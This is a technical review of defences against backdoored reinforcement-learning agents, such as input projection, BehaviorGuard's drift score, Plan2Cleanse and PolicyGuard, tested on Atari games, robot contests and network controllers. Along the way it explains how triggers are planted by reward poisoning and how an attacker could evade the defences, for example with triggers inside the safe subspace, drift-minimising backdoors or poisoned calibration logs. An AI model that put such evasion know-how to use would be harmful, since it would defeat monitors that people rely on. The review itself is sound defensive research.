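In their abstract, Bharti and colleagues simplify the requirement to the order of D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) and call the number of clean interactions small. But with a common discount factor of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 10⁸. The table sets every other quantity to 1, including d, and ignores log(2/δ), which in Breakout is tiny compared with D.

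| | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in an observation, D | 32 | 28,224 |
| Directions kept, d | 24 | About 20,000 |
| Samples used to test the choice of d | 40 | 32,768 |
| Samples required for ε = 1 | 3.2 billion | 2.8 trillion |

For Breakout, the guarantee requires about 86 million times as many samples as the authors used. Choosing a larger ε does not solve this. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so a guarantee with ε = 100 would be vacuous, yet it would still require about 280 million samples.

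Setting the other quantities to 1 is also generous. The formula contains a factor of d, which raises the Breakout figure to about 6 × 10¹⁶. The ratio ‖Σ‖/g is at least 1, because the gap between two eigenvalues can't exceed the largest one, and it may be much larger. The authors kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰. If the gap is also about 10⁻¹⁰ and ‖Σ‖ is 1, the ratio contributes another factor of 10²⁰.

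A higher eigenvalue cut-off might widen the eigengap and so reduce the samples required, but it would increase the approximation error. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies √ρ by 10,000, so it becomes useless if the user discards much variation. If all of the roughly 8,200 directions discarded in Breakout had true eigenvalues just below 10⁻¹⁰, then ρ would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷ and, with L = 1, the approximation error would be about 9 out of a possible 100.

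The theorem gives a number of samples that is always enough under its assumptions, but the method can work with far fewer. This may be partly because observations often lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. According to *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), the number of samples needed to estimate a covariance matrix then grows with its effective rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, times the logarithm of D. If the largest eigenvalue is 10 and thousands of others add up to 10, the effective rank is only 2. But that result measures accuracy relative to the largest eigenvalue, which is too coarse to separate directions with eigenvalues near 10⁻¹⁰.

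The projection works for a simpler reason when the trigger uses part of the observation that never varies in clean runs. If a pixel is 0 in every clean frame, it is also 0 in every saved observation and in every direction those observations span, so the projection sets it to 0 even if the user has saved only one observation. The projection therefore completely removes a trigger made of such pixels, even if the covariance estimate is inaccurate.

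Learning enough of the legitimate directions for the policy to play well takes more samples. A set of n saved observations spans at most n dimensions, and every other eigenvalue of Σₙ is zero, so a safe subspace with 20,000 dimensions requires at least 20,000 samples. The 32,768 samples used for Breakout exceed this minimum but are far fewer than the theorem requires.

### The experiments

Bharti and colleagues used the kind of reward poisoning described earlier to train a backdoored policy for each of two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy received 32 numbers from the game's memory, eight bytes from each of the last four time steps. One of the 32 is always zero in normal play, and the trigger set it to 255, the highest value a byte can hold. The triggered agent walked up to its opponent and let itself be beaten. In Breakout, the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel square at the top left of the arena,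 which made the agent stop moving and quickly lose its lives.

For each number of clean samples, n, the authors ran four trials of five episodes and reported the mean and standard deviation. They varied n from 1 to 24 in Boxing and from 2,048 to 36,864 in Breakout. In both games, the sanitised policy's triggered return rose with n until it matched the original policy's clean return. They did not plot the sanitised policy's clean return separately, but it must equal the triggered return on average if the projection removes the trigger completely.

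The Boxing trigger is an ideal case for the defence because the byte is zero in every clean observation, so the projection erases the trigger at any n. The low returns with few samples must therefore come from the projection discarding information about the fight, and returns rise as more samples restore it. For Breakout, the same argument holds only if the square covers pixels that stay dark in clean play.

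These results show that the method can restore a policy's full performance with a practical number of samples, even when an observation contains 28,224 numbers. They provide little evidence about the most important assumption, because the authors chose both triggers and placed one in a byte that the game never uses. Twenty episodes per point is also a small sample for games whose scores vary widely.

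### Choosing the number of dimensions

The theorem takes d as given, but in practice the user has to choose it. Bharti and colleagues plotted the singular values of the covariance matrix (which equal its eigenvalues) on a logarithmic scale and looked for the first steep drop. The drop came after 24 dimensions in Boxing and near 20,000 in Breakout, so the safe subspace for Breakout includes about 71% of all the directions.

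In tests with the trigger present, the policy's return fell when d was too small, because the projection removed details that the policy needed. The return also fell when d was too large, because the subspace then included directions from E⊥, which let the trigger back in. At d = D, the projection changes nothing and the agent has no protection.

Using a logarithmic scale can change how many directions the user keeps. Uddin and colleagues define d by the largest absolute difference between neighbouring singular values, although they fixed d at 20 in their main experiments. For the values 100, 40, 10, 1 and 0.00000001, the largest absolute difference is between 100 and 40, so the user would keep only one direction. On a logarithmic scale, by far the largest drop is between 1 and 0.00000001, so the user would keep four.

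A user who does not know the trigger can detect when d is too small, but not when it is too large. If d is too small, the sanitised policy will play badly in the clean environment, where the user can measure its return. If d is too large, the sanitised policy will play as well there as the original, because the extra directions make no difference to clean observations. Bharti and colleagues could see the harm from a large d because they had the trigger. A cautious user could choose the smallest d that preserves the clean return, but this would not protect against a trigger within those d dimensions.

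### What the guarantee is relative to

The theorem can compare the sanitised policy with the best possible policy only because it assumes that the suspect policy is optimal when no trigger appears. The proof uses this assumption to replace V* with V₀. Without the assumption, the rest of the proof still works if E comes from the suspect policy's own clean observations, but it only limits how far the sanitised policy's return can fall below the suspect policy's clean return.

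Suppose the best possible return is 95, the suspect policy earns 80 in clean runs, and the two error terms add up to 2. The sanitised policy is then guaranteed to earn at least 78 when the attacker uses the trigger, which is 17 below the best possible return. The user can measure the suspect policy's clean return but usually can't find out the best possible return. Projection does not fix a driving policy that is bad at junctions even without the trigger, whether the supplier made it that way carelessly or deliberately.

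## How well has the projection defence held up in later tests?

Five later papers test the projection defence, with results ranging from full recovery to a score worse than with no defence. Four of them propose a competing method and compare it with projection, so their authors had more reason to tune their own method than projection. The fifth extends the defence to mobile networks.

### A missing brick in Breakout

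The theorem covers only triggers that lie entirely in E⊥, perpendicular to the variation in clean observations. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* describes an attack that breaks this assumption. The researchers used the stronger version of the *TrojDRL* attack to plant two triggers in Breakout agents: a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the top left corner of the screen and a brick missing from the wall.

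Projection removed the white square trigger. With Bharti and colleagues' settings of 32,768 clean samples and 20,000 directions, the agent scored slightly more than it did in clean games without the defence. The defence did not improve the score against the missing brick trigger at any sample size. Changing the number of directions also made little difference, apart from a small rise in score above 25,000.

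Bricks disappear in every normal game, so the pixels that the trigger changes also vary in clean observations, and the projection keeps them. The game's mechanics prevent this particular gap from appearing in practice, but the safe subspace still contains it, because a subspace includes every sum and difference of its members. Suppose a column has an upper and a lower brick, and the ball always breaks the lower one first. If 1 means present and 0 means broken, the clean observations (upper, lower) are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The arrangement (0, 1) never occurs, so an attacker can use it as a trigger. The projection leaves it unchanged because (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1).

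Keeping fewer directions (a lower d) probably wouldn't help. A brick is a large block of pixels that change together, so it has a high variance, while the ball covers a few pixels and is rarely in the same place. Lowering d far enough to hide the missing brick would probably hide the ball first.

This result comes from one trigger in one game, but it shows that an attacker can find a trigger inside the safe subspace without much trouble. The attacker has the same environment as the user, so they can estimate the safe subspace and check that a trigger survives the projection before they publish the policy.

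None of these five papers tested projection against triggers made up of an opponent's moves. Guo and Huang describe the defence as designed only for altered observations, and Yu and colleagues left its entries blank for two-player contests. When the trigger is an opponent briefly standing still, the observations are unaltered and each may look ordinary, so the filter has nothing to remove.

### Tests on Atari games

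Three papers compare projection with other defences on Atari games, using small patches as triggers. Yu and colleagues tested it alongside BehaviorGuard, which monitors the agent's action probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested it alongside Plan2Cleanse, which searches for better actions in a simulator. Yuan and colleagues tested it alongside SHINE, which fine-tunes the policy.

| Test | Game | No defence, clean | No defence, triggered | Projection, clean | Projection, triggered |
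|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Breakout | 445 | 33 | 212 | 221 |
| Yu and colleagues | Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 282 | 429 |
| Yu and colleagues | Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 902 | 825 |
| Chen and colleagues, *Plan2Cleanse* | Breakout | 22.93 | 16.25 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Chen and colleagues, *Plan2Cleanse* | Pong | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Breakout | 22.33 | 16.40 | Not given | 2.5 |

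In tests by Yu and colleagues, projection raised the triggered score in all three games but lowered the clean score by 46% to 61%. In Breakout and Seaquest, the clean and triggered scores were close, as expected if the projection removes most of the patch. The agent's main problem in those games was that it could no longer see the game properly. This failure differs from the missing brick, where the agent could see the game well enough but could also see the trigger.

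The Space Invaders result is harder to explain because the agent scored 147 points more in triggered games than in clean ones. If the projection had removed the patch completely, the two scores would have been about the same, and chance is unlikely to produce such a gap over 1,000 games. Either part of the patch remained after the projection and happened to help an agent that was already playing badly, or the two sets of games differed in some other way.

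Chen and colleagues report a much better result for projection. It had the highest triggered score of the four defences they compared in both games, ahead of their own method, which scored 0.95 on Pong and 20.50 on Breakout. Projection also reduced the clean score by only 3% on Pong and 6% on Breakout.

In their table, the clean and triggered entries for projection are identical, down to the standard deviations (0.973 ± 0.009 for Pong and 21.46 ± 0.22 for Breakout), and the same is true of BIRD. This could happen for projection if the filter erases the patch exactly and both tests use the same random seeds, because the policy would then receive the same inputs and play the same games. It is less plausible for BIRD, which changes the weights but leaves the patch in the observation, so the patch would have to make no difference to any action in any game. The researchers may instead have measured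 one condition and entered the result twice. Their discussion of the table does not mention the match, so it is safer to treat each pair as a single measurement.

### Why do the Atari results disagree?

The largest disagreement is on Breakout, where Chen and colleagues measured 21.46 and Yuan and colleagues measured 2.5. Differences in scoring or attack strength can't explain the gap, because Chen's team chose settings to match the SHINE paper, and their undefended agents scored almost the same as Yuan's, both with and without the trigger. Both teams also used a 3-by-3 patch.

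The projected agent's score of 2.5 is far below the 16.40 that the agent earned with the trigger present and no defence. If the projection had only failed to remove the patch, the score would have stayed near 16, so the filter must have ruined the agent's normal play. Yuan and colleagues used the official code with its default settings, tried several cut-offs for the singular values and reported the best result. The defaults may not have suited the way they processed their agent's images. The comparison doesn't include the projected agent's score without the trigger, which would have made the damage obvious. Chen and colleagues, in turn, could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even after exchanging several emails with its first author.

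The scores from Yu and colleagues are on a different scale because their Breakout agent plays much longer games. Chen and colleagues stopped Breakout after 550 steps and ended Pong at the first point, so their Pong scores can only be between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues also used a milder attack on Breakout, showing the trigger on 20% of steps. Their undefended agent kept 71% of its clean score, compared with 7% in Yu's test, so a defence that did nothing would look much better in Chen's results than in Yu's.

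A fairer measure is the share of lost points that a defence recovers. On Breakout, projection recovered (21.46 − 16.25)/(22.93 − 16.25), or 78%, in Chen's test and (221 − 33)/(445 − 33), or 46%, in Yu's. The gap between the two tests is smaller on this measure, but it remains.

The number of clean samples doesn't simply explain the rest of the difference. Chen and colleagues got the better result with fewer samples, 12,000 clean steps. Yu and colleagues, at least in their timing tests, used ten episodes of up to 2,000 steps, or up to 20,000 observations. How well the samples cover the situations the agent will meet probably matters more. At 550 steps per game, 12,000 steps come from at least 22 games. Those games and the test games all stop while much of the wall is still standing. An agent that scores 445 passes through far more arrangements of bricks, and ten games show only a few of them.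 The projection then discards legitimate details that were missing from the samples.

Setting d, the number of directions kept, too high can worsen the effect of a small sample. If a user collects 12,000 observations but keeps 20,000 directions, the samples determine at most 12,000 of them. The software chooses the rest arbitrarily, and some of these may preserve part of the trigger. A user can avoid this by discarding every direction whose eigenvalue is practically zero.

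Running times also varied. The missing-brick experiments took days, whereas Yu and colleagues needed 0.93 hours to set up the projection and 1.29 hours to play 1,000 games with it on a recent gaming GPU. Without the defence, the games took about 14 minutes. Yuan and colleagues object that the method scales badly. The set-up computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of pixels per frame, so doubling each frame's height and width would multiply it by 64. A method that is slow on Atari could therefore become impractical with an ordinary camera.

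### Controllers for mobile networks

Uddin and colleagues applied projection to a setting with much smaller observations. In an open radio access network, an operator can buy control programs from outside vendors to manage its mobile phone masts. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as bitrate, error rate and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. The researchers used recorded network data to build agents with four backdoor attacks, and kept 20 directions in the projection. In most cases, the trigger cut the return from about 0.2 to around −4.7. Projection restored all of the lost return for all four attacks.

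Small observations make the safe subspace easier to estimate, because the minimum number of samples is about 20 here instead of 20,000. The measurements are also strongly correlated, since signal strength changes little from one step to the next and bitrate tends to fall when errors rise. As a result, 20 of the 160 directions capture most of the normal variation. These make up 12.5% of the space, compared with 71% in Breakout, so the projection would remove far more of the length of a trigger that pointed in a random direction.

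The paper reports full recovery even with n = 8, but calls these eight "states" in one place and "episodes" in another. An episode has 50 steps, so eight episodes would give up to 400 observations. Eight single observations span at most seven directions once their average is subtracted, but in the paper's tests, returns became stable only from about ten directions. Eight episodes therefore seems more likely.

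The task is also unusually easy. The controller can only maintain the service or degrade it, and in clean operation it should always maintain it. A filter that replaced every observation with the clean average would probably score 100% too. The result shows that the projection removed the trigger, but not that it preserves the detail needed for a harder control task.

The full recovery depends on how the researchers built the triggers. They started with a realistic disturbance, which lowered the bitrate and raised the error rate, and then removed the part that lay inside the safe subspace. This guaranteed that the theorem's main assumption held. When they used the whole disturbance, projection failed against three of the four attacks.

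| Attack | Length of trigger in E⊥, relative to the whole | Length left after projection | Return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

For SleeperNets, the part of the trigger in E⊥, which the projection removes, has 67.4% of the trigger's length. The part that survives is longer, at √(1 − 0.674²), or 74%. The two lengths add up to more than 100% because they are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, in which only the squares add up. Uddin and colleagues suggest that operators could use the share in E⊥ to judge how well the defence covers them, but an operator would need to know the trigger to calculate it.

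The projection defence assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace, which can be less realistic when the observation is small. A Breakout screen has corners where nothing ever happens, but the network controller relies on all eight of its measurements, and they all vary in normal operation. An attacker who fakes a weak signal is imitating something that really occurs, so much of the trigger lies inside the safe subspace.

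The defence also needed clean calibration data in these tests. When 10% of the data contained the realistic disturbance, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the estimated subspace then included the trigger's directions.

The researchers had more success with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation and reconstructs it. They trained it only on clean data, and it recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return for all four attacks. An autoencoder can learn which values occur together, so in the two-brick example it could turn the impossible (0, 1) into an arrangement that does occur. But it has no guarantee like the theorem's, and this test was as lenient for the autoencoder as for the projection.

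### When could projection replace new training?

Projection is most credible when the attacker can alter only parts of the observation that stay constant in clean operation, such as an unchanging border in a fixed camera's image or a field in a data feed that always reads zero. The tests on simple patches mostly support this, but the result from Yuan and colleagues is the exception.

The user also needs clean samples that cover the agent's normal work. A drop in clean return as large as the one Yu and colleagues measured would be a reason to collect more data or give up on the method, but a small drop would not rule out a trigger inside the safe subspace.

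The self-driving car that Bharti and colleagues use as an example does not fit these conditions well. As the car moves, almost every pixel of its camera image takes on many colours, so a sticker on a road sign would probably survive the projection at least in part. So would forged but plausible sensor readings and unusual arrangements of ordinary objects, and the method does not cover triggers made up of an opponent's moves. For such agents, a user who can train a new policy in a trustworthy environment should not treat projection as a substitute. Projection could still be worth running while the new policy trains, provided that the clean return stays high, since it would stop an attacker who used a simple patch.

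## Can a defence catch and correct bad actions while the agent runs?

The projection defence filters each observation separately. Other defences that need no retraining use information beyond the current observation, such as the previous observation, how often the agent usually takes each action, or a simulator's forecast of the next few steps. Some correct the agent, while others only raise an alarm and leave the user to decide what the agent should do instead.

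### Predicting the clean observation

Most environments change predictably from one step to the next, but a patch that suddenly appears does not fit the pattern. *Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early defence based on this idea. The defence first runs the suspect policy in a clean environment for 50,000 steps and trains a neural network to predict each observation from the previous observation and action. During operation, it compares each prediction with the actual observation. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the policy receives the prediction instead.

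The defence was tested on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The better-trained agent averaged 2,994 points without the trigger and 998 when the attacker showed it on one step in twenty. The defence raised the triggered score to 2,214. When the attacker showed the trigger on two consecutive steps in every twenty, the defence raised the score from 64 to only 679.

The second triggered step is harder because the network must predict from its own last prediction instead of a trustworthy observation. If each prediction adds an error of 0.4 and each step multiplies the existing error by 1.5, the error is 0.4 after one step, 1.0 after two, 5.3 after five and 45 after ten. The policy can make this worse, because a slightly wrong observation may lead to a different action, which takes the robot somewhere the network predicts less well.

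Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to make predictions that lead the policy to choose the same action as the real observation would. The predictions became less accurate (their average distance from the real observation rose from 0.41 to 0.63), but the resulting actions moved closer to the correct ones (their distance fell from 0.70 to 0.39). The score in the two-step attack rose to 3,085, about the same as with no attack.

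The experiments did not include an attack longer than two steps, but an attacker can leave a patch on the screen for a whole episode. The policy would then act on predictions alone, with nothing to correct them. The method also depends on the trigger contradicting a prediction. A lava pattern that is there from the first frame contradicts no prediction, and the network may correctly predict that an opponent will stand still, because that is a real event.

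### BehaviorGuard's drift score

Yu and colleagues monitor the policy's output instead. They argue that any backdoor must shift the probabilities of the agent's actions to work reliably, whatever its trigger looks like. Their defence, BehaviorGuard, measures this shift, which they call drift.

The user first records clean runs and calculates the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability that the policy gives to each action k. If the policy gives action k a probability of pₜ,ₖ at step t, the drift score is

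BDSₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ)/(σₖ + ε))²,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each term measures how many standard deviations an action's probability is from its clean average. The guard then works as follows:

1. A step counts as drifting if its score is above the 95th percentile of the scores in clean runs.
2. The guard switches on when the last five steps have all drifted.
3. While it is on, it replaces each action with a reference action with probability 0.5, and otherwise lets the policy's choice stand.
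4. The reference action for step t is the most common action at step t in the clean runs. When the list of reference actions runs out, the guard starts again from the top.

Suppose a Breakout agent can move left, stay still or move right. In clean runs, the average probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and the 95th percentile of the scores is 5.

| Situation | Left | Stay | Right | Drift score |
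|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean step | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Clean step, ball far to the left | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.8 |
| Trigger present, target action "stay" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 27.6 |
| Trigger present, disguised target action "left" | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.0025 |

On the third line, the probabilities are 1.75, 7 and 1.75 standard deviations from their averages, so the score is ½ × (3.06 + 49 + 3.06), or about 27.6. If the trigger stays on the screen, the first four bad actions go through, and the guard replaces about half of the bad actions from the fifth onward.

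The second line shows why the guard waits for five drifting steps in a row. A sensible, confident move can exceed the threshold, which is set so that 5% of clean steps do. If clean steps drifted independently, the probability of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The real probability must be higher because neighbouring steps are similar.

An attacker can exploit the wait before the guard switches on. In the toy problem of Bharti and colleagues, the attacker needs only one triggered step, so the guard would never switch on.

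### What BehaviorGuard achieved

The table gives the authors' own results over 1,000 rounds of each task. The Atari figures are scores and the rest are win rates in percent. QMIX and COMA are two algorithms for training cooperative teams.

| Task | No defence, clean | No defence, triggered | BehaviorGuard, clean | BehaviorGuard, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 465 | 518 |
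| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 775 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,673 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (humanoids) | 48.7 | 18.3 | 51.0 | 47.8 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 33.0 | 15.9 | 33.3 | 36.6 |
| Run to goal (four-legged robots) | 49.9 | 18.8 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| Team trained with QMIX | 99.1 | 21.9 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.1 | 35.7 | 95.3 | 94.2 |

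In all nine tasks, BehaviorGuard brought the agent's performance with the trigger close to or above its performance without it, and it barely reduced performance in clean runs. SHINE scored higher than BehaviorGuard with the trigger in Breakout (571) and Space Invaders (952). BehaviorGuard did slightly better than SHINE in the three contests, where the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent.

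BehaviorGuard's advantage was larger against attacks designed to be hard to find. In a reward-constrained attack, the attacker keeps the altered rewards within limits, which leaves less evidence for defences that look for strange rewards. BehaviorGuard recovered 109% of the lost performance, SHINE 72% and BIRD 64%. In a sequential attack on Atari, a patch moved clockwise through the four corners of the screen over four steps, and the bad behaviour began afterwards. BehaviorGuard recovered 98%, SHINE 88% and BIRD 74%. In a sequential attack on cooperative teams, the figures were 95%, 84% and 82% respectively. SHINE and BIRD both try to reconstruct the trigger, which is difficult when it is spread over several steps, whereas BehaviorGuard needs no information about what it looks like.

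Some of these results are puzzling. In Breakout, the defended agent scored 53 points more with the trigger than without it, far too large a difference to be chance over 1,000 games. Yu and colleagues attribute recoveries above 100% to "regularization effects". Alternatively, the reference actions may help the agent for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. If so, the recovery figures overstate how much of the backdoor's damage the guard prevents.

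The drift score needs a list of probabilities for separate actions, but the robots in the contests choose continuous joint movements. The paper leaves continuous-action policies to future work, so it is unclear how drift was calculated in three of its nine tasks. The paper reports that the contests also need a measure of how quickly the distribution of drift scores changes. Without it, triggered win rates reached only 26% to 36%.

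### What BehaviorGuard takes for granted

The reference action depends on the time, not on the state of the game. If the agent usually moves left at step 300 in clean runs but the ball is on the right this time, the guard sends the paddle the wrong way. A list indexed by time makes sense if every episode unfolds in almost the same way, as it can in a game with a fixed start and little randomness. It makes much less sense for a car, because the most common steering action 40 seconds into earlier trips is unrelated to the road ahead.

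This makes the near-complete recovery in Breakout surprising. The episodes may have been similar enough for the list to work. Or the guard may only have to interrupt the attacker's chosen action often enough for the policy to cope, in which case almost any replacement would do. The experiments varied the replacement probability, the length of the window and the size of the trigger, but did not include random replacements, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

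The guard also needs clean runs, either new ones or old logs, to set its averages, thresholds and reference actions. Suppose 10% of the baseline steps in the Breakout example contained the trigger. The average probability of "stay" would rise from 0.2 to 0.27 and its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.23, so the score of a triggered step would fall from 27.6 to about 5.8. One baseline step in ten would now have that score, so the threshold, set at the 95th percentile, would be at least as high and a triggered step would never exceed it. A user who uses old logs from a deployed agent therefore has to be sure that nobody attacked it while they were recorded. Yu and colleagues add that the baseline may need updating when the agent meets new opponents.

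The last line of the example table shows what an attacker who knows about the guard might try. BehaviorGuard executes whichever action has the highest probability, so a backdoor that gives "left" a probability of 0.41 and "right" 0.39 sends the paddle left every time with almost no drift. Such a policy might be hard to train, or it might play worse in clean games. BehaviorGuard was not tested against an attacker who minimises drift, which the paper leaves to future work, so its results apply only to attackers who were not trying to evade it.

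### Plan2Cleanse: finding the trigger in advance

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues search for the trigger before the agent is deployed. The defender plays the opponent in a simulator and looks for a sequence of moves that makes the suspect agent fail. Each sequence is scored by the negative of the agent's return, so the score is higher when the agent does worse.

There are far too many sequences to try them all. A humanoid opponent's move consists of 17 numbers, so ten moves make 170. The defence uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method well known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a state and each branch is a move by the opponent. The search repeats four steps:

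1. It follows the existing branches to a node at the edge of the tree.
2. It adds a new move there. With a fixed probability, it picks the move at random from all possible moves. Otherwise it picks one at random from the region around the best move so far, meaning all moves that are closer to that one than to any other the search has tried.
3. It simulates the suspect policy's response and the steps that follow, and adds up the reversed rewards.
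4. It passes the total back up the tree, where each earlier move keeps the best total found after it.

The search therefore concentrates on moves that have already done damage but still tries some random moves. The defender replays the best sequences to confirm that they work. The criterion for failure depends on the task. A humanoid fails if it falls over, while an ant (the four-legged robot) fails if its return is far below what it earns against random opponent moves.

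The third test environment was a simulated mobile network, where the attacker controls one phone and triggers the backdoor by sending the base station's controller a special pattern of signal measurements. The researchers built controllers that respond to the trigger almost always, sometimes or rarely. For each setting, they ran the search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each, and counted how often it found at least one working trigger.

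| Search method | Humanoid | Ant | Network, responds often | Network, responds sometimes | Network, responds rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.030 | 0.586 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| PolicyCleanse | 0.609 | 0.595 | 0.949 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.735 |

Plan2Cleanse did much better than PolicyCleanse except on the most responsive networks, where the two were about equal. The Ant result is less impressive because random moves succeeded in 59% of searches, which means harmful sequences must be common there. The searches found no valid triggers in benign agents, which suggests that the method detects backdoors rather than general weaknesses.

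For the stealthiest networks, about 27% of searches found nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it from different starting points. If searches were independent, three would all fail about 2% of the time (0.265³). But some triggers are probably harder to find than others, so a search is more likely to miss a trigger that an earlier search missed.

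The search is simpler for Atari games. The defence divides the screen into 49 squares, covers each in turn and checks whether the agent's action changes. If covering one square often changes the action when covering any other does not, that square probably contains the trigger.

### Plan2Cleanse: choosing a better action

While the agent runs, the defence compares each opponent move with the trigger moves it has found. If a move falls within the region around one of them, the defence simulates several hundred short futures from the current state. It adds random noise to the suspect policy's actions in the first steps of each future, then lets the policy act normally. The defence executes the first action of the future with the highest return. The policy's original action is always among the candidates. When no opponent move looks suspicious, the policy runs unchanged.

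In the humanoid race, the trigger held the backdoored agent's win rate to 34.7%. PolicyCleanse, which fine-tunes the policy, raised it to 39.7%. Plan2Cleanse raised it to 53.3%, above the benign agent's 47.0%. A benign agent would probably also win more often if it could simulate hundreds of futures before acting, so part of Plan2Cleanse's gain may come from planning in general. Testing the benign agent with the same planner would have shown how much of the gain does.

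In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, below PolicyCleanse's 40.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's subtle, widely spread effects in that task. Looking only a few steps ahead may not reveal the harm in time, and all the candidates are variations on what the backdoored policy would do. In the mobile network, the defence kept the average data rate above 11.5 GB/s for the less responsive controllers, close to the benign policy's 12.1 GB/s.

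Planning also takes a lot of computation. Each corrected action in the two races requires simulating 500 futures of four steps each, or 2,000 steps. If a robot acted 50 times a second, the simulator would have to run 100,000 steps per second while the threat lasted, which is about the speed that *MuJoCo Playground* lists for training on one A100. Pong needs 1,000 steps per action and Breakout 600. The network controller needs only 50, which took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, fast enough for a control system with between 10 milliseconds and one second to respond.

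The simulator must also be able to start from the agent's current situation, predict how the opponent will behave and calculate the reward. Many users who have all this could train a new policy instead, if they had the time and computing power. Plan2Cleanse also can't protect them from a trigger that the search missed, because the planning wouldn't start.

### Detectors that only raise an alarm

Guo and Huang designed PolicyGuard to detect triggered steps without correcting them. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. The uncertainty is low for situations that resemble the training data and high for unfamiliar ones. Guo and Huang trained the model on 20,000 clean episodes of the suspect agent's observations and actions, and used its uncertainty at each step as the alarm score.

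The model needs a complete episode, which does not exist while the agent is still running. PolicyGuard therefore takes the missing steps from stored runs. At step 50, for example, it joins the 50 real steps to the later steps of a stored run and calculates the uncertainty at step 50. It repeats this with many other stored runs and averages the middle half of the results.

Guo and Huang report an average AUROC of 0.856 for patches and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if two triggered steps score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean steps score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the triggered step scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about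 0.83.

STRIP, a method adapted from image classifiers, did better on patches (AUROC 0.900), but it needs the agent's action probabilities, which a vendor may not reveal. It also failed when the researchers replaced the trained backdoor with an ordinary "if" statement that switches to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears. A user who can only query the agent cannot see such a switch. STRIP's AUROC fell to 0.482, while PolicyGuard's was 0.868.

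Unlike Yu and colleagues, Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the defence. In two contests, the attacker started from the victim's normal actions and added noise only within the detector's tolerance. The backdoor worked only when the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, twice the usual share. Even then, the agent won fewer normal games and the alarm scores rose. This is encouraging, though another attacker might find a better way to hide the bad actions.

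Someone with access to the policy's weights can monitor the network's internal activity instead. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* describes a simple detector for the grid world in which a pattern of lava squares is the trigger. The researchers recorded the policy's neuron activations over 10,000 clean episodes and took the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles as normal. The detector flags an episode if too many neurons have activations outside this range. It caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones, and its AUROC reached 0.98 in the best version tested.

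This is a strong result for an in-distribution trigger, the kind that defeated projection. However, the 92% and 3% come from the best of nine detectors, each with 80 possible alarm levels, and choosing the best one required triggered episodes that a real defender would not have. The test also scored whole episodes, so it does not show whether the alarm comes before the agent steps into the lava.

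### How many false alarms?

AUROC does not measure how often a detector would interrupt a healthy agent. For a recent attack called Q-Incept, Guo and Huang also report error rates at a fixed alarm level. On Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

In a clean episode of 1,000 steps, a 10% error rate means 100 false alarms on average. If false alarms were independent, the chance of an episode without any would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Keeping the chance of even one to 5% would then require an error rate per step of about 0.005%, which is about 2,000 times lower. Real false alarms probably come in clusters, which reduces the number of separate interruptions but not the average of 100 flagged steps.

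Rare triggers make the problem worse. If the trigger were present on ten steps in every million, the detector would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13,000 would be real. Guo and Huang tested on equal numbers of triggered and clean steps, so their results don't show this effect.

Waiting for several alarms in a row before intervening, as BehaviorGuard does, reduces false interventions. If errors were independent, five false alarms in a row would have a probability of 0.1⁵, so there would be about one false intervention in every hundred episodes of 1,000 steps. But the detector would flag five triggered steps in a row only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the time, so a short attack would usually get through.

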